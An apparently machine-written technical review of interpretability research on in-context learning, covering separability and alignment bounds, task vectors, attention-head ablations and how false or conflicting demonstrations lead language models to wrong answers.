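A model can give the wrong label even when information about the query's class reaches the end of the prompt. It chooses between two labels based on the hidden state's component along the difference between their unembedding vectors, but the two classes may differ mainly along another direction. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, turn this into a bound on accuracy. They use "separability" for how well a linear boundary can divide the classes' hidden states, and "alignment" for how well that division matches the one set by the unembedding vectors. In their experiments, demonstrations improved alignment far more than separability.

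### A ceiling on accuracy

Take $n$ queries whose correct labels are A or B, each a single token. Let $h_i$ be the final hidden state at the last token of query $i$. For a direction $v$ of length 1, separability is the share of queries on the correct side of a boundary through the origin at right angles to $v$:

$$S(v) = \frac{1}{n} \Big( \#\{i \in A : v \cdot h_i \ge 0\} + \#\{i \in B : v \cdot h_i < 0\} \Big)$$

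The maximum separability $S^*$ is the highest value of $S(v)$ over all directions. The theorem states that accuracy cannot exceed $S^*$.

The proof is short. Let $v_{AB}$ be the label direction, which is $u_A - u_B$ scaled to length 1. To answer A, the model must score A at least as high as B, so $v_{AB} \cdot h_i \ge 0$. To answer B, it must score B higher, so $v_{AB} \cdot h_i < 0$. Every correctly answered query is therefore on the correct side of the boundary for $v_{AB}$, which gives

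$$\text{accuracy} \le S(v_{AB}) \le S^*$$

Accuracy reaches $S^*$ if two conditions hold, which Yang and colleagues call output alignment and directional alignment. Output alignment means that no other token in the vocabulary outscores both labels. Directional alignment means that the label direction separates the classes as well as possible.

For example, suppose class A has hidden states at $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and class B at $(1, -2)$ and $(-1, -2)$. The vertical direction separates them fully, so $S^*$ is 100%. If the label direction is horizontal, the model answers A for both points on the right and B for both on the left, and gets 50%. As the label direction turns towards the vertical, accuracy stays at 50% until 26.6 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 1/2, then jumps to 100%. Between 26 and 27 degrees, accuracy doubles, while the cosine of the angle between the label direction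 and the vertical rises only from 0.44 to 0.45.

With more data points, accuracy would change in smaller steps, but a given cosine still wouldn't correspond to a fixed accuracy. The label direction doesn't have to be exactly vertical, since any direction past 26.6 degrees works equally well.

### How the measures approximate the two properties

Searching every direction for the best one is impractical, so Yang and colleagues calculate approximations from the hidden states after each layer.

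| Measure | Calculation | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Separability score | Accuracy of a logistic-regression probe, trained on half of the queries and tested on the other half | Maximum separability |
| Output alignment | Logit-lens accuracy over the whole vocabulary | Accuracy if the model stopped at this layer |
| Singular alignment | Largest absolute cosine between the label direction and the top two singular vectors of the centred states | Match between the label direction and the best separating direction |
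| Variance-based alignment | Share of the total variance along the label direction | Whether the label direction is a main direction of spread |
| Mean-based alignment | Gap between the class averages along the label direction, divided by the standard deviation within classes | How clearly the label direction separates the classes |
| Composite alignment | Variance-based times mean-based alignment | Both the size and the clarity of the separation |
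| Effective dimension | $(\sum_k \sigma_k^2)^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^4$, where $\sigma_k$ are the singular values | Number of directions with substantial variance |

The mean-based measure, like manifold capacity, falls as each class spreads out, but it counts only spread along the label direction. Effective dimension uses no labels, so it is at best indirect evidence about either property.

The four-point example shows how these measures can mislead. (The calculations here and in the rest of this part are not from the paper.)

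| Label direction, degrees above horizontal | Accuracy | Singular | Variance-based | Mean-based | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.95 | 0.62 |
| 27 | 100% | 0.89 | 0.32 | 2.04 | 0.66 |
| 45 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| −45 | 0% | 0.71 | 0.50 | −4.00 | −2.00 |

Singular alignment gives a perfect score to the horizontal label direction, which is useless for telling the classes apart, because the horizontal is the second singular vector and the measure uses whichever of the top two fits better. Two dimensions exaggerate this problem, but in a real model a leading direction could just as well reflect topic or sentence length. The singular and variance-based measures also ignore sign, so they cannot distinguish 45 degrees, where every answer is right, from −45 degrees, where every answer is wrong. Mean-based alignment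 handles both problems better, although it too changes smoothly at the point where accuracy doubles.

Yang and colleagues evaluate at most 1,000 queries per dataset, and even their smallest model has hidden states with 2,048 dimensions. If no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, some direction puts every query on the correct side, even if the labels were assigned at random. $S^*$ is then 100%, and the theorem implies only that accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The probe score is more informative than $S^*$ because the probe is tested on new queries, but the theorem does not apply to that score, and a model's accuracy can exceed it.

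For datasets with more than two labels, Yang and colleagues calculate the measures for each pair of labels and average them. They prove a corresponding bound on accuracy, but it can be very loose. Suppose there are six labels, and on every query the correct one outscores four of the other five. The model then gets 80% of these pairwise comparisons right but still mislabels every query.

### Separability first, alignment later

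Yang and colleagues tested seven Llama and Gemma models (2 to 70 billion parameters) on six datasets, three for classifying sentences or questions and three for natural language inference. Prompts normally had eight demonstrations.

In Llama 2 70B, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. The measures of directional alignment rose sharply only after that. Effective dimension grew during the first stage and shrank during the second, as the hidden states concentrated along fewer directions. The other models showed the same two stages. Without demonstrations, separability was only slightly lower, but alignment rose much less and effective dimension kept growing.

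Changing the demonstrations had a similar effect. Increasing their number from 4 to 24 steadily improved alignment but barely changed separability. Choosing demonstrations that resembled the query raised both accuracy and alignment.

When the researchers replaced the labels with symbols such as @ and #, accuracy fell and the later rise in alignment was much flatter. To see why, they applied the unembedding to the leading singular directions of Llama 2 70B's hidden states on SNLI, an inference dataset with the labels "true", "maybe" and "false". The token "False" appeared at layer 24, although no demonstration used it as a label. The symbols first appeared at layer 45, and both kinds of token remained near the final layer. The model had apparently begun to express the classes in ordinary words, which then competed with the labels the prompt required.

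In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026), Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues repeated the layer analysis on Llama 3 8B with the datasets SST-2 (film reviews), AG-News (news topics) and TREC (question types). On all three, probe accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers, while alignment rose sharply only in the final ones. This supports the two-stage pattern, but the replication is narrow because Yang and colleagues had already tested this model and two of the datasets.

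The replication also measures alignment differently, as the cosine between the hidden state and the unembedding vector of the correct label. That cosine can be high even when the model is wrong. If the correct label's vector is $(3, 1)$, the other label's is $(3, -1)$ and the hidden state is $(3, -0.1)$, the cosine with the correct label is 0.94, but the other label has the higher score. A rise in the cosine may therefore only mean that the hidden state has moved towards all of the labels.

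### Naming a label and choosing the right one

Yang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the right label outscores every other token in the vocabulary. On six datasets, Llama 2 70B is right 0.24% of the time without demonstrations and 80.57% of the time with eight. Picking one of the permitted labels at random would average 39%, so much of the improvement could come from learning which labels are permitted.

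The scoring in Cho and colleagues' circuit study supports this reading, because they compared only the labels' scores. With that method, Llama 3 8B got 50.65% without demonstrations and 68.55% with four, a gain of about 18 points. Yang and colleagues report a rise from 0.30% to 76.20% for the same model. The papers used different datasets and numbers of demonstrations, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

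Another result from Choraria and colleagues suggests that the label direction may already work fairly well without demonstrations. They measured how demonstrations change the hidden state and averaged that change over many queries. They then multiplied the resulting vector by a scale factor, added the same vector to the hidden state of each query without demonstrations, and read off the answer with the unembedding. On SST-2, the best combination of layers and scale factor reached about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for the model with demonstrations.

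Adding the same vector to every query's state moves both classes equally, so it cannot improve their separation along any direction. It can only raise the labels above other tokens and shift the balance between the two labels. The original states must therefore have differed enough along the label direction to allow 86% accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' view that, without demonstrations, the classes separate along the wrong direction. However, accuracy was much lower on AG-News and TREC, so their view may be right for tasks with more labels.

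*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the near-zero scores occur because, without demonstrations, the hidden state contains answers to many possible tasks at once. For example, after "Donald Trump, label:", a model may continue with "President" when the intended answer is "Male".

They tested this by inserting a small trained filter into the last token's hidden state without changing the model's weights. The first half of the filter extracts a few directions from the state, and the second half maps them back into the hidden-state space. They trained a filter for Llama 3.2 1B to answer "positive" or "negative" on SST-2, then retrained parts of it to answer "A" or "B" instead.

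| Part retrained | Accuracy with the new labels |
|---|---|
| Both halves | 88% |
| First half only | 0% |
| Second half only | 84% |

The directions extracted for the old labels evidently worked almost as well for the new ones, and only their connection to the output had to change. We would expect this if the classes were separable but misaligned. But the filter learned from the correct answers, so its success doesn't show that demonstrations work the same way.

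Some errors remain even when the model can choose only among the labels. In their circuit study, Cho and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B's choices under this restriction with those of a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average hidden state. Across six datasets, the model got 66.19% right and the classifier 83.24%, so the hidden states separated the classes better than the label scores did. However, the classifier had an advantage because it learned from 256 labelled examples, while each prompt contained only four.

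### What removing attention heads can prove

To find out which heads produce separability and alignment, Yang and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads twice. They identified previous-token heads by how much attention each token gives to the one before it, and induction heads by how much attention the last token gives to the demonstrations' labels. They then zeroed the outputs of the top 10% of heads in each ranking and, as a control, those of an equal number of other heads chosen at random. The accuracies are averages over the six datasets.

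| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |
| Gemma 7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
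| Llama 3 70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |

Removing previous-token heads mainly lowered separability, while removing induction heads severely lowered alignment but left separability largely intact. Yang and colleagues conclude that previous-token heads produce the first stage, separability, and induction heads produce the second, alignment.

The control makes this result harder to interpret in the smaller models. Removing random heads lowered the scores of the three largest models by only 1 to 3 points, but lowered those of the four smallest by 27 to 38. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything that later layers normally receive from it, including any part that is the same for every prompt. Some of the damage in the smaller models may therefore be unrelated to the heads' specific function. However, random removals do not always cause serious damage in small models. In *A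 circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing every induction head brought models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters down to chance on synthetic token sequences, while removing as many random heads had little or no effect.

The accuracies without induction heads are far below the 39% expected from random labels, so the models must have been producing tokens that were not labels. Yang and colleagues observed this directly in their later study of recognition heads, where removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy mainly because the models stopped naming valid labels. This outcome is likely because the ranking selects heads that attend to any demonstration's label, right or wrong. An accuracy near zero therefore shows a loss of output alignment but gives little evidence about whether the model could still separate the classes along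 the label direction.

That later study also separated the two kinds of alignment by adding head outputs to hidden states. Outputs from recognition heads moved the states closer to the span of the labels' unembedding vectors. Outputs from the heads that favour the correct label turned the states towards that label without moving them closer to the span as a whole.

Cho and colleagues' circuit study suggests that a model can still choose between labels when its last token cannot attend to the demonstrations' labels. When they blocked this attention in every layer of Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, to 58%, which was still higher than without demonstrations. They scored only the labels, so the model could not fail by naming something else. One of the parallel routes they describe may explain the remaining accuracy. The token before each demonstration's label may already have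 retrieved information from earlier demonstrations, which the last token can then copy.

When Yang and colleagues removed previous-token heads and tested the model on prompts without demonstrations, separability and alignment also fell substantially. These heads seem to help the model process any sentence, so a model without them may fail because it no longer processes the query properly. Removing induction heads had almost no effect on the same prompts, as expected when there are no labels to attend to.

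Yang and colleagues also asked models to name a famous person's profession when none of the four demonstrations in the prompt had that profession as its label. Llama 2 70B still got 57.78% right, which copying a label from the prompt cannot explain. Its accuracy fell to 37.78% without induction heads and to 1.11% without previous-token heads. Removing induction heads usually does more harm, and Yang and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that these heads depend on having the right label in the prompt. Removing previous-token heads also did more harm in Llama 3 70B, but in Llama 3 8B accuracy was lower without induction heads (6.67%) than without previous-token heads (15.56%). In the other four models, the number of correct answers after each removal differed by at most two out of 90.

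All of these experiments remove heads from a model that usually succeeds, and report averages over whole datasets. They can show that the model needs certain heads, but an ordinary wrong answer may have a different cause. To establish that weak induction heads cause such errors, researchers would have to show that those heads contribute less on the queries the model gets wrong, and that strengthening their contribution corrects the answers.

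## Does the model fail to infer the task or to apply it?

Suppose a prompt shows four pairs of binary numbers, each combined by the same hidden operator, XOR, and the model gets the fifth pair wrong. It may have inferred the wrong operator, or it may have inferred XOR but applied it incorrectly. The wrong answer often fits both explanations. *BDH-CQ* (2026) makes this point about grid puzzles, where a correct rule applied incompletely looks the same as a narrower rule applied in full. To distinguish them, researchers look inside the model for a representation of the task that they can separate from the query.

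### Extracting and inserting a task vector

Groups led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd independently found such representations in 2023 and 2024, as *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes. Hendel's procedure works as follows for antonyms.

1. Run the model on "big → small, wet → dry, fast →" and record the hidden state at the last arrow after some layer.
2. Run the model on "early →", with no demonstrations, up to the same layer.
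3. Overwrite the hidden state at this arrow with the recorded one, and run the remaining layers.
4. Repeat for each layer and keep the one that works best, usually near the middle of the model.

If the model now answers "late", the recorded state is a task vector. It came from a prompt with a different query, so it cannot contain the answer. The remaining layers have to get "early" through attention and find its opposite. Researchers often average the vector over many prompts to remove traces of the old queries. Todd's group built their task vectors, which they called function vectors, from the average outputs of selected attention heads.

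These vectors worked on many tasks, though better on some than others. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later measured the effect in Llama 13B over five groups of tasks. The model got 10.3% right with neither demonstrations nor a vector, and 72.3% with a vector taken from prompts with ten demonstrations.

The vectors encode more than the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors from French prompts pushed models towards French answers, and that those from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket.

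### The encoder-decoder account

Han and colleagues start from the Bayesian account of in-context learning and divide the process into two stages. The model first infers the task from the demonstrations, which they call encoding, and then applies it to the query, which they call decoding. A model that can compute XOR will still fail if it can't infer that XOR is the operator, and it will also fail if it identifies the operator but can't compute it.

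In the small regression transformer, the ability to infer the task and the ability to apply it developed together. Partway through training, the hidden states for one of the four hidden patterns had separated from the rest, while those for the other three still overlapped. Patching in the average state of another pattern made little difference when both patterns were among those three, but sharply raised the error when one of them was the separated pattern. At that point the model had two procedures for the four patterns, and by the end of training it had one for each.

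Han and colleagues studied language models with two families of six tasks. In one, the model is given a sentence and has to return the first word of an unstated part of speech, such as the first noun. In the other, it has to combine two five-digit binary numbers with an unstated operator. They added a null task with random answers to each family to show what the hidden states look like when there is nothing to infer.

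Their measure of encoding is task decodability. For each task, take 100 prompts and record the hidden state $h_i$ of the token just before the answer. For each state, find its ten nearest neighbours among all the others and let them vote on which task it came from. With $z_i$ as the true task, $\hat{z}_i$ as the winner of the vote and $N$ as the total number of states,

$$\text{TD} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{z}_i = z_i]$$

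They calculate this score at every layer and use the layer where it is highest. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the highest score was at layer 15 for parts of speech and layer 13 for binary arithmetic.

Nouns, pronouns, AND and OR formed clear clusters as the number of demonstrations increased, while adjectives, prepositions, XOR and XNOR stayed mixed with the null task. Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy, and this also held in Llama 3.1 70B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Decodability and accuracy both rose during the pretraining of OLMo 7B.

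Each of these comparisons has only about six tasks, and a shared cause could produce the pattern. AND and OR are common in ordinary text, so they may be easier for a model both to recognise and to compute. The score also depends on which tasks are in the comparison, as Han and colleagues point out, so a task can become less decodable just because the researcher adds a similar one.

High decodability may not even be necessary. When Han and colleagues trained a transformer on linear, sparse linear and leaky-ReLU regression, the tasks' hidden states overlapped heavily although the model learned all three. They suggest that one algorithm serves for all of them, which leaves nothing to separate. (An appendix to the same paper instead describes clearly separated states for a mixture of regression families, so this result needs replication.)

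### What the interventions changed

Han and colleagues then replaced the hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B with the average hidden state for either the correct task or the null task. On tasks with well-separated states, the correct average raised performance by up to about 14% and the null average lowered it by up to about 15%. On tasks with overlapping states, the gain was only about 2% and the drop only about 6%.

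They conclude that poor encoding makes the vector ineffective. But the XOR vector is an average over prompts on which the model usually fails. If the vector has little effect, it may contain little information about XOR, or the later layers may be unable to compute XOR even from a good vector. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Two further experiments are more informative. In one, Han and colleagues fine-tuned either the first ten layers or the last ten on each family of tasks. In the other, they left the weights unchanged and named the task in the prompt. All figures are for prompts with four demonstrations.

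| | Parts of speech: decodability | Accuracy | Binary arithmetic: decodability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues emphasise the second row, where better encoding and much better accuracy go together. In the third row, tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy on binary arithmetic by 40 points, even though it cannot affect decodability at layer 13, where they measured the encoding. Much of the original model's failure must therefore have arisen, or at least been correctable, after that layer. Ambiguous demonstrations do not explain the failure, because their 20 pairs of digits single out one of the six operators in more than 99% of prompts (a calculation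 that is not in the paper).

This may be a failure of application, but tuning could also have trained the attention heads in the last ten layers to infer the operator from the demonstrations again. The comparison shows the depth at which the model fails, and depth corresponds only loosely to inference and application.

Naming the task avoids that problem. On parts of speech, it brought decodability close to its maximum but raised accuracy by only nine points, to 34.4%. Han and colleagues warn that the decodability score may partly reflect the added words, since in binary arithmetic it was high even in the first layers, but this concern doesn't apply to accuracy. The model still failed about two times in three after reading "Find the first noun in the sentence", so working out the rule was not its only problem. In binary arithmetic, naming the operator more than doubled accuracy, which suggests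 that inference accounted for more of the failure there.

### One vector as one demonstration

Dong and colleagues offer a different reason why task vectors fail. Under their linear combination conjecture, an inserted task vector acts as a single demonstration that is a weighted sum of the original ones. They call such vectors "representative demonstrations" in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper.

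The argument starts from regression in which inputs and outputs are both lists of numbers and $y = Wx$ for an unknown matrix $W$. As in the single gradient step from zero that one layer of linear attention can perform, the model estimates $W$ as

$$\hat{W} \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

Suppose that the task vector compresses the demonstrations into one pair, with weights $\beta_i$. The estimate from that pair alone is

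$$\hat{W}_{\text{vector}} \propto \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, which means that every prediction is a multiple of the same output, whatever the query.

The two-dimensional identity map, $y = x$, is the simplest case where this matters. The demonstrations are $(1, 0) \to (1, 0)$ and $(0, 1) \to (0, 1)$. Adding them with equal weights gives the compressed pair $(1, 1) \to (1, 1)$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $(1, -1) \to (1, -1)$. The table shows each estimate's predictions. The estimates from the compressed pairs are halved to correct for those pairs' greater length.

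| Query and correct answer | First demonstration only | Both demonstrations | One compressed pair | Both compressed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

One demonstration is right only for queries along its own direction. Two perpendicular ones recover the whole map. The compressed pair contains something from both demonstrations but still fails on the first two queries, and a second, independent combination repairs it. (If the two demonstrations were independent but not perpendicular, they would still determine the map, but the model would need more than one gradient step to find it.)

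Dong and colleagues derived the compression by analyzing linear transformers trained on prompts with an arrow between each input and output. At certain stationary points of the training loss, the arrow positions collect weighted sums of the demonstrations. In small trained models, inserting such a vector worked about as well as giving one demonstration. The weights can be unequal. Dong and colleagues found that later demonstrations counted for more in a language model too. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that an important attention head in Gemma 2 2B treats ambiguous demonstrations differently from clear ones.

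### Tests in language models

Dong and colleagues tested language models on tasks combined with their inverses. In the two-way version of the uppercase task, "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b", and the prompt mixes demonstrations of both. They proved that a rank-one matrix can map $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. So a single vector should fail on two-way tasks, except for copying and perhaps antonyms. These are some of their results for Llama 7B with ten demonstrations.

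| Task | One way: full prompt | One way: vector | Two ways: full prompt | Two ways: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| Present tense to gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Present tense to past | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The results follow the predicted pattern, but the rank limit can't be literally true of this model. If the vectors for the 26 lowercase letters are linearly independent, turning them into uppercase needs a matrix of rank 26. A rank-one matrix would send them all to multiples of one vector, so the model could output at most two different letters, yet the inserted vector got 91% right. Copying 26 letters needs a high rank for the same reason. The proof considers only one pair $x$ and $y$ at a time, so it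 doesn't explain why copying worked.

A simpler reading is that the vector selects an operation the model already has, such as "make uppercase" or "give the opposite". A two-way task requires a different operation depending on the query, and neither a single demonstration nor a blend of both kinds shows when to use each. This reading fits the errors on the uppercase task, where the model gave the correct letter in the wrong case. It also keeps the more plausible half of the conjecture, that the vector is about as effective as one demonstration. That estimate is slightly too low, since in Llama 13B the vector beat a single real demonstration by 85% to 56% on grammatical tasks and by 51% to 45% on two-way tasks.

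If one vector carries too little information about the task, several should help. Dong and colleagues inserted a separate vector at every arrow in prompts that also contained one to four demonstrations. This raised Llama 13B's accuracy on two-way tasks by 1.3 to 2.1 points over inserting one vector at the last arrow. The gains fit the prediction, but they are about as large as the variation between repeated trials. The prompts also contained real demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several vectors instead of one. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) provides separate support, finding that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each specific to a subtask.

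With the full prompt, Llama 7B got the two-way uppercase task right every time, so these results don't show that in-context learning has a rank limit. Its attention heads could compare each query with the individual demonstrations and use the relevant ones, whereas a fixed vector is set before the query arrives. The 55% reflects what was lost in compression. On the present-to-past task, however, accuracy with the full prompt itself fell from 98% to 52%. This is a failure of in-context learning that the limit on vectors does not explain.

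### Weak vectors in models that learn well

A model that learns well in context can also produce a poor task vector. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on regression and other synthetic tasks. In a three-layer model, inserting a task vector gave a squared error of about 0.25 on linear regression, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. In eight-layer models the vectors were almost useless, although the same models learned well from full prompts. Information about the task was spread over several layers and mixed with information about the query, so no single hidden state contained all of it.

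The researchers then trained models to form better vectors. At each step, they took the hidden state $\tau_i$ from a chosen layer after $i$ demonstrations, inserted it into a prompt that contained only a new query, and added the resulting error to the usual one:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \Big[ \ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}}; \tau_i),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big) \Big]$$

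Here $M$ is the model, $f$ the task and $P_i$ the prompt with $i$ demonstrations and the next query. With a middle or late layer, the vector worked about as well as the full prompt. Accuracy with the full prompt hardly changed on the regression tasks, so a weak vector had not been limiting accuracy there. Accuracy did improve on several unfamiliar prompts, such as ones in which the rule changed partway through. On two benchmarks of artificial languages, the models were also more robust to randomly altered labels. The extra loss gives the model additional training examples as well as a better vector, so either could explain these gains.

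Researchers may fail to find a task representation because their extraction method is poor. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained task vectors directly on correct answers, and these outperformed extracted ones and worked at any layer. Researchers may also look in the wrong directions of the hidden state. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define a task vector as the average hidden state for one task minus the average for all tasks, in the limit of a long context. In their small transformers, the hidden state for a familiar task was a weighted mixture of these vectors, with weights close to each task's probability given the context. On new tasks, models trained on enough different tasks used directions almost at right angles to all of the task vectors. Someone who measured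 only the task vectors' directions would have wrongly concluded that these models had inferred nothing about the new tasks.

### Tests that separate poor inference from poor application

Failure to decode a task, or to transfer it in a vector, is therefore weak evidence that the model did not infer the task. The useful tests either supply the task in another way and check whether the model's answers improve, or look for signs of which task the model inferred.

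| Test | If inference failed | If application failed |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule in words | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy stays low |
| Insert a vector trained on correct answers | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy stays low |
| Ask the model to identify the rule | It picks the wrong one | It picks the right one |
| Compare wrong answers with those of other rules | Many match another rule | Few match any rule |

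*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) reports a case that looks like failed inference. Given ten demonstrations of turning past-tense verbs into the present tense, GPT-2-large reached only 18% accuracy. With a single vector, trained for this task and added to the hidden state of every query, it reached 62% on verbs outside the training set. One constant vector cannot store the answers for individual verbs, so the frozen model must already have been able to do most of the conversion, but the demonstrations had failed to trigger it. On antonyms, the model reached 70% with demonstrations and only 42% with the trained vector, so the full prompt supplied something that the vector could not.

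Jhingran's small study covers only two GPT-2 models. Llama 7B converts past to present correctly 99% of the time when given ten demonstrations, so the failure depends on the model as well as the task. Jhingran concedes that a stronger prompt, such as an explicit instruction, might have narrowed the gap.

In GPT-2-large, extracted vectors scored no more than 10% on any of Jhingran's tasks, including ones the model learned well from demonstrations. In Llama 7B, they did well on the same kinds of task. The rank of the mapping is the same in both models, so it cannot explain the difference.

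Asking current agents to identify the rule gave the opposite diagnosis, a failure to apply it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues on computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra picked the correct rule 97.3% of the time before acting but succeeded in only 57.7% of the runs. The gap was larger on robot tasks. Across the agents, success after choosing the wrong rule occurred in at most 6% of cases, so identifying the rule appears to be necessary. However, the questions were multiple choice, and recognising a rule in a list is easier than producing it. *Beyond Prediction* uses a finer test, checking which components of the rule a model recovers.

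Stating the rule has a similar weakness, because a written instruction may not put the model in the same state as a rule it has inferred. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) examine this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extracting function vectors from both short instructions and demonstrations. If the states differ, a model could apply a rule it reads but fail to apply the same rule when it infers it. Its success after an instruction would then wrongly suggest that it had failed to infer the rule. Comparing the model's wrong answers with the answers other rules would give avoids this problem, because the prompt stays the same. If a model's errors on XOR are exactly what OR would give, it probably inferred OR and applied it correctly.

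## How do attention heads turn misleading demonstrations into wrong answers?

Researchers can most easily trace a wrong answer to a wrong rule when they put that rule in the prompt themselves, by giving some demonstrations false labels. If the model then gives the answer those labels imply, attention heads have probably carried the error from the demonstrations to the query. Researchers can then look for those heads and remove them.

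### Copying false labels

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compared prompts whose labels were all correct with prompts whose labels were all wrong. The wrong labels followed a consistent swap within each prompt. In the paper's toy dataset, for example, every plant might be labelled "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant/vegetable". The paper tested eleven models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 text-classification datasets.

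GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate with 40 false demonstrations than with 40 correct ones. On datasets with more than two labels, its tendency to choose the swapped label doubled as the number of demonstrations rose to 40, so its errors weren't just random.

Measured with the logit lens, accuracy with correct and false labels was similar in the early layers, then diverged between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. After that, it kept rising with correct labels and fell with false ones. When Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of all attention heads after layer 16, average accuracy with false labels rose from 37.4% to 47.6%. Zeroing the late MLPs instead barely changed it. But in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), zeroing the late heads brought no gain.

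To find individual heads, they gave each head the score

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{other classes}} a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the head's attention from the query to the label of demonstration $i$, and $L$ is the number of possible labels. A head scores high if it attends to the labels of demonstrations from the query's own class. Halawi and colleagues took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J on the toy dataset and zeroed their outputs. Across the 14 datasets, the gap between correct and false demonstrations shrank by 38.9% on average, and accuracy with correct labels fell by only about one point. Removing five random heads barely helped.

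The score used to identify "false induction heads" selects heads that match the query with similar demonstrations and read their labels, whether or not those labels are correct. A model needs to do this to learn any new labelling. If the demonstrations were labelled correctly, the same heads would presumably copy the correct label.

Whether the model failed is also debatable. The swap is consistent, so a learner that relied only on the demonstrations would give the swapped label too. Halawi and colleagues considered this possibility and replaced the labels of a film-review dataset with "A" and "B". The early layers then no longer beat chance when the demonstrations were false. This suggests that the early layers rely on the labels' ordinary meaning, but it doesn't rule out that the late layers were simply learning the new labelling. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the early layers may reflect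 task recognition and the late ones task learning.

Random labels make a better test because they leave no mapping to learn. They lowered GPT-J's score by 15 points. Removing the same five heads closed 31% of that gap on average, while removing five random heads widened it by 19%. The results varied a lot between datasets, and on some the gap grew, but overall these heads seem to copy labels even when the labels carry no information.

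### One false demonstration among several

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose tasks that a model cannot do from prior knowledge. In one of them, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times:

*8 ? 6 = 14; 3 ? 5 = 8; 7 ? 2 = 5; 9 ? 4 = 13; 6 ? 3 =*

The third demonstration uses minus, which would make the answer 3, but the other three use plus, which makes it 9. In the other task, invented words stand for colours and objects, and one demonstration gives the wrong colour.

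The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion. Without demonstrations, the models got 32% to 42% right on the operator task and 3% to 8% on the invented words. Guessing among the three operators would get about a third right. With four correct demonstrations, the models got 82% to 99% right across both tasks.

One false demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and by 58 points in the worst case. Accuracy fell even when there were seven correct demonstrations alongside the false one, and the size of the drop depended on the false one's position. When the false demonstration turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer matched the false demonstration's operator in 81% of cases for Qwen3 4B and 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. Choosing at random between the two available wrong operators would produce a match in 50%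 of cases.

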